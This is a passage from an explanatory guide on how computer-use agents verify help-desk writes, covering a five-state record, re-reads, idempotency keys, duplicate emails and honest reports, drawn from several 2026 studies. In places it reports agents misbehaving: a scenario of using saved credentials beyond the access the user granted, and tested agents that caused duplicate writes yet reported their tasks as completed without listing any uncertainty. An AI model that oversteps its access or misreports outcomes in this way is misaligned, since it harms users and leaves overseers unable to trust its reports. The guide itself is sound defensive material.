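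An agent that has access only to the screen shouldn't obtain wider access to check its work. The browser may contain a login cookie that would let it call the help desk's API as the user, or a saved password for an administrator's page. But the user allowed it to resolve a ticket through the interface, not to use those credentials elsewhere. OpenAI advises developers to limit access to what the task needs, and says that text on a page can't grant permission. A message such as "Sign in as administrator to confirm this change" therefore doesn't authorize the agent to sign in.

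The tools an agent uses to check its work can also let it do much more. Google warns that its Chrome tool lets an agent inspect and modify any data in the browser. Playwright lets developers restrict which sites the browser can reach, but describes these limits as "not a security boundary" because they don't affect redirects.

A safer solution is a small function that uses a read-only key to return one ticket's status, its replies and the time of its last change. This gives the agent better evidence than the whole network log and exposes far less of the user's data.

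Without such a function, the agent can ask the user to open the ticket on another device, or report what it couldn't verify. *Verify by Doing* tells evaluators that not having access to the final state doesn't prove failure, and the agent shouldn't report failure on that basis either. For ticket 4127, it could write: "The page shows the ticket as Resolved. I couldn't check whether the server saved the change or sent the email."

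## Waiting, retrying and reporting when the outcome is uncertain

An agent that can't check the server can honestly say so, but it can often do better by waiting, looking again and then deciding whether to repeat the change. To do this, it has to track what it knows about each write and be able to mark the outcome as "unknown", because treating every write as a success or a failure leads to false reports or duplicate emails.

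### A record for each write

Clicking Submit on ticket 4127 makes two writes, the new status and the email, so the agent's record needs two entries. Each entry is in one of five states.

| State | Evidence the agent needs | Example from ticket 4127 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | None; the agent makes the entry just before it acts | It is about to click Submit |
| Shown | The page displays the new value | The green badge |
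| Confirmed | The stored record contains the new value | A fresh read from the server returns "Resolved" |
| Failed | The server refused, or the value is missing after the request has settled | The server's response is "Category is required" |
| Unknown | The time limit passed, the response got lost, or two checks disagree | The page reports a timeout |

After a timeout, an entry becomes "unknown" instead of "failed", because the server may still have carried out the request. For the email, "confirmed" means only that the help desk has recorded it as sent.

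The agent should make the entry before it clicks. Then, if it crashes between the click and the next screenshot, the entry shows that there may be a write to check. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a system for agents' tool calls that likewise stores the intended action before sending the request. After a crash, the system checks with the service it was writing to and classifies the request as having taken effect, not having taken effect, or unknown.

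The model's own claims shouldn't change an entry. *StructAgent* (2026) describes a system with a similar rule. Statements from the system's planning and acting parts go into a timeline, but they can't change an outcome from "pending" to "verified". The system also has a "reverted" state, which would suit a ticket that a colleague reopens after the agent has confirmed it.

It helps to record where the evidence for each entry came from. *VeriCUA* (2026) distinguishes between the recorded run, the current interface and persisted data such as files and databases. An old screenshot or a second look at the same page is only enough to mark an entry "shown". To mark it "confirmed", the agent has to check the stored data, either directly or through a page that it knows has just loaded that data.

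### Published designs with a middle outcome

Some existing systems have an outcome between success and failure, but they wouldn't necessarily use it for a green badge.

*EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves successful procedures and replays them later. After a step, a model compares the before and after screenshots and chooses "succeeded", "progressed", "pending" or "blocked". "Pending" is for an operation that seems to be settling, with no clear obstacle, which would fit a page with a spinner. But a step counts as "succeeded" if the expected result is directly visible, so the badge on ticket 4127 would probably qualify.

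In the EchoPath experiments, replay with OpenAI's Codex completed 145 of 159 tasks. It used a median of about 20,000 tokens, compared with about 586,000 for a method that used past runs only as advice for planning. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether the "pending" outcome prevents false successes.

*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for finished runs, built mainly to train agents. Its verifier labels important steps "success", "failure" or "uncertain". The final judge treats an uncertain step as a possible failure unless the rest of the run clearly shows that the uncertainty doesn't matter. The reward is either 0 or 1, so it doesn't record the uncertainty. That's reasonable for training, but a user needs to know whether a task failed or its outcome is unknown.

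In one OS-Themis example, an agent had to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note. The verifier approved all four steps it checked because the text was visible in the right place. A separate reviewer then found that the agent had never saved the file and had typed "world" instead of "World". Across 1,409 runs, OS-Themis was on average 7.7 percentage points more accurate than one earlier judging method and 18.8 points more accurate than another. These results don't show how it handles changes that a server later refuses.

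TaskVM, the system in *Task-State Governance*, comes closest to the record described above. It displays the desired value next to the observed one, along with any values that must not change. Entering "Resolved" as the desired status doesn't change the observed status, which stays "Open" until a new observation shows otherwise. A verifier that doesn't share the acting agent's reasoning then decides whether the desired and observed values match.

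TaskVM passed 21 of 36 test tasks, compared with 18 for an ordinary agent using the same model, and took about 2.2 times as long. According to the paper, the ordinary agent often stopped before asynchronous web updates had been saved, which is very similar to the problem on ticket 4127. But the researchers don't count those cases separately, and three extra tasks is a small difference. TaskVM's verifier also checks only what a person could see on screen, so a new screenshot of the green badge could pass.

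So there is no measured benefit yet for late rollbacks from any of the three designs.

### The procedure

The following procedure uses the five states:

Before acting, the agent records the write as "attempted", with the old value, the new value and the time. It then acts, and if the screen shows the new value, it marks the write "shown".

wait until the request settles or the time limit passes
if the server clearly refused:
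    mark the write "failed"
else:
    re-read the value from the server
    if the new value is missing, or a mistake would be costly:
        re-read it by another route

    if every reading shows the new value:        mark the write "confirmed"
    else if every reading lacks it
         and the request can't still arrive:     mark the write "failed"
    else:                                        mark the write "unknown"

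confirmed:  go on
failed:     fix the cause and retry, unless the attempts have run out
unknown:    retry only if a repeat would do no harm; otherwise report it
```

On ticket 4127, an agent that can read the server's response would mark both writes "failed" after ten seconds. It could then fill in the missing category and submit again. An agent that can only see the screen could wait 17 seconds, the wait worked out earlier for a slow server with lagging database copies, and open the ticket in a new tab. It would find the ticket "Open" with no new reply. If it didn't know whether the request could still reach the server, it would have to mark both writes "unknown".

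The agent also needs a limit on attempts. *Coati* (2026) describes a system for phone agents that counts consecutive failures of the same action. Waits and screenshots neither add to the count nor reset it, so an agent can't retry forever by pausing between clicks.

### How much a re-read reveals

Suppose again that 2% of writes fail. A re-read still shows the new value for 5% of the failed writes, perhaps because it comes from browser storage. It also misses 1% of the saved writes, perhaps because a database copy lags behind. These error rates are only illustrative. Out of 100,000 writes, they would give:

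| | Re-read shows the change | Re-read doesn't show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed writes | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Saved writes | 97,020 | 980 | 98,000 |

If the change is present, the chance that the write failed is 100 / 97,120, or about 0.1%, down from 2% after the first screenshot.

If the change is absent, there is about a 66% chance (1,900 / 2,880) that the write failed. An agent that resends it immediately will therefore duplicate a saved write in about 34% of cases. Even a 1% miss rate produces many false alarms because saved writes are much more common than failed ones.

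A second reading helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first:

```
P(failed | absent twice) = 0.02 × 0.95² / (0.02 × 0.95² + 0.98 × 0.01²)
                         ≈ 0.995
```

Two quick readings of the same lagging database copy aren't independent. If whatever hid a saved change from the first reading has a 50% chance of hiding it from the second, the figure is only about 79%. If the second reading always repeats the first, it adds no information. The procedure therefore uses another route for the second reading.

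The two readings can also disagree. If the change is missing from the first reading but present in the second, the chance of failure is about 9%, assuming independent errors. The agent should mark the write "unknown" or take a third reading.

Whether to resend also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If the chance that the write is missing is 66%, resending is better than doing nothing as long as a duplicate is less than about twice as bad as a missing write. At 99.5%, resending is still better if a duplicate is up to about 180 times as bad. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, whose simulated agents checked before they retried, suggest replacing the agents' yes-or-no decision with a confidence estimate of this kind. An agent could use the estimate to choose between retrying, waiting and asking a person, but they haven't tested this.

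### When the request may still arrive

The calculation assumes that the request has settled. If it is still pending, every reading will lack the change for that same reason, no matter how many routes the agent uses to check.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't guarantee that an action happens exactly once. Suppose an agent sends a customer an email and gets a timeout. The request may be lost or only delayed, and every check gives the same result in both cases until the delayed request arrives. An agent that always finishes the job when the request is lost must eventually resend the email. If the delay is long enough, the same check results will lead it to resend before the original request arrives, and the customer will get two emails.

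The agent can avoid this only by waiting for the longest time a request can take, as it would before trusting a reload, but few services publish that limit.

Li also tested nine models in simulated email, ticketing, billing and similar services. The agents called tools instead of using a screen, and a ledger recorded every effect. When only the response was lost, six of the stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the write in just 0.5% of runs. They checked, found the change and continued without retrying. When the request was still in transit, the same models duplicated the write in 56% of runs.

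Some agents waited before resending, but not long enough. The delayed requests took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent them, and all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending created a duplicate. Nearly all of them had allowed for the documented delay in reading new data, but not for the unknown delay before the request took effect.

In a further test, the harness made the agent wait a set time before checking and resending. The table shows how often the agent completed the task without a duplicate.

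| Method | Request arrives after 90 seconds | Request arrives after 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average time per run with the longer delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added wait | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Idempotency keys, attached by the harness | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

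Waiting works very well when the delay is short and the agent knows how long it can last. With long, unpredictable delays, even waiting an hour wasn't enough in many runs. The method in the last row instead prevents the server from acting twice on the same request.

A weak check can lead to more duplicate writes than no check at all. The stronger models duplicated 28% to 31% of ordinary writes that they could read back, but only 13% of those they couldn't. They relied on a check when one was available, even if it couldn't show a delayed request. Otherwise, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who could see the true outcome.

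### Setting a status twice or sending an email twice

An action is **idempotent** if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Unlike sending an email, setting a ticket to "Resolved" is normally idempotent, so an agent can often repeat it without checking whether the first attempt worked.

Xu compared three kinds of write whose responses were lost or delayed. For each type of fault, the simpler systems added a second alert in all 16 trials and updated a ticket twice in all 17. But in the 17 trials that moved a case from one state to another, they never made the change twice, because the server first checked that the case was still in its old state.

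Each repeated ticket update was a separate operation, even though the updates may have left the same final value. On a real help desk, the second update could send another notification or overwrite a colleague's newer change. An agent should check the ticket's current status before repeating an edit, even one that looks harmless.

On ticket 4127, the Submit button both sets the status, which is safe to repeat, and sends the reply, which is not. If the agent finds that the reply went out but the ticket is still "Open", it should change only the status and leave the reply box empty.

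The agents in Li's tests didn't seem to be more careful with writes they couldn't undo. After an unclear error, they repeated emails and comments without checking in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible writes, although this difference could be due to chance. For faults that an immediate check could resolve, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% when the task didn't include a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once.

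Harnesses shouldn't retry such writes automatically either. When Li added a common kind of automatic retry, the share of runs completed without duplicates fell from 72% to 50%, because the harness repeated the request before the model could check.

### Idempotency keys

An **idempotency key** is a label that identifies one intended action. The client sends it with the request, and the server remembers it. If another request arrives with the same key, the server returns the first result and doesn't act again:

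```
POST /tickets/4127/replies    key: reply-4127-a    → sends the email
POST /tickets/4127/replies    key: reply-4127-a    → returns the first result
```

This also works when the first request is merely delayed. Whichever copy arrives first sends the email, and the server ignores the other.

When Li let every write accept a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, without help from the harness. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". A changed key makes the retry look like a new action, so the harness should assign one key to each entry in the agent's record and keep the same key for every attempt.

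How long a key lasts also affects which repeated requests are blocked. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes business tools that compute a key from selected parts of the request and store it for 24 hours by default. This stops a retry from creating a second ticket, but it could also block a second ticket that the user wanted, for example if a customer reported the same fault twice in a day. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues include a time period in the key, which allows the same action again later. However, a retry just after the period changes would get a new key and would not be recognized as a duplicate.

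An agent that has only the screen usually can't set an idempotency key, because the front end builds the request. The front end may create its own key, but the agent can't see when it does. If it creates one key per form, clicking again on the same form is safe, but reloading the page may produce a new key. If it creates one per click, the key protects against automatic retries but not against the agent clicking again.

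Servers can recognize some repeats without a key from the client. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes a real case in which a service accepted a request and started work, but a proxy in front of it returned an error. The sender repeated the identical request eight seconds later. The developers fixed this by having the server store each sender and the exact content of its request for 30 seconds, and answer any repeat with the original response. A help desk could catch a double click this way, but it would probably miss a slightly different reply that an agent types a minute later.

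An agent can avoid duplicating an action and still not know whether the action was completed. When Xu kept the keys but turned off the check after a crash, there were no duplicates, but the outcome was unclear in all 100 crashes that followed a completed action. The agent therefore still needs to check before it reports success. These safeguards also slow the system down. Xu's full system handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one.

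### Checking many writes in one pass

An agent with 50 tickets to resolve can submit them all, wait 17 seconds after the last one, and then load a fresh list of tickets to compare with its record. By then, the earlier writes will have had more than 17 seconds to settle. Waiting 17 seconds after each ticket would take about 14 minutes in total.

With the error rates used above, the list would lack the change for one or two tickets on average, and the agent could check those individually. If errors are independent, the chance that the agent wrongly reports at least one of the 50 tickets as resolved would fall from about 64% to about 5%. But if the list comes from browser storage, it could be wrong about many tickets at once, so the agent should also check a few in another way.

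An agent should confirm that a write succeeded before taking a step that depends on it and would be hard to undo. In the share-trading run described earlier, the agent should have confirmed the sale before spending the proceeds. An agent also shouldn't email a customer that a refund has gone through while the refund is still pending.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. The database reports success, and the workflow releases the next job. Each part works correctly, but none checks what the database now contains. The paper argues for comparing the approved change with the stored one before dependent work begins.

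The record can support this if each entry lists the writes it depends on, as in *StructAgent*. *StructAgent* checks progress at the boundaries between milestones instead of after every click, which seems a sensible compromise for long tasks. A developer could decide which boundaries matter most by using TaskVM's three categories of action: those the agent can reverse, such as clearing a draft; those it can only compensate for, such as sending a mistaken message, which it can follow with a correction; and those that are irreversible, such as completing a payment.

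### Wording the report

An agent should report what it saw separately from what it confirmed. It should also report what it did about anything uncertain, so that the user doesn't accidentally repeat those actions.

| Situation | Sample report |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | "Ticket 4127 is Resolved. I confirmed this at 10:43 with a fresh read from the server. The ticket lists one reply as sent, but I can't see whether it reached the customer." |
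| Failed | "Ticket 4127 is still Open and no reply has gone out. The help desk requires a category. Which one should I use?" |
| Unknown | "I submitted ticket 4127 at 10:42 and the page timed out. At 10:44 it was still Open with no reply. The request may still go through, so I haven't sent it again." |
| Many writes | "I confirmed 48 of 50 tickets as Resolved. The server refused the change to 4139. I don't know the outcome for 4151." |
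| Pending order | "The site accepted the sale but lists it as pending. I haven't placed the purchase that depends on it." |

The share-trading agent could have written the last report. In both failed runs that Yin and colleagues examine in detail, evidence against the agent's final answer was visible on the page when the agent gave it. An agent should therefore look for words that contradict its conclusion, such as "pending", before it reports.

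Users may not notice the uncertainty on their own. In the user study of TaskVM, people who supervised an agent through a chat window were 71% confident on average in their answers about the state of the task, but only 9 of their 20 sets of answers were completely right. With TaskVM, confidence was about the same and 12 of 21 sets were right. The samples are too small to show that TaskVM helped, but the results are a good reason to put unconfirmed items at the top of a report.

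An agent may not report its doubts even when it has a place to list them. Li's agents finished each run with a form that had a field for uncertain operations. In 90% of the runs that had produced a duplicate, they reported the task as completed, and in 80% they also left that field empty. A harness could instead fill in the field from the record and prevent the task from being marked complete while any required write is still "attempted", "shown" or "unknown".
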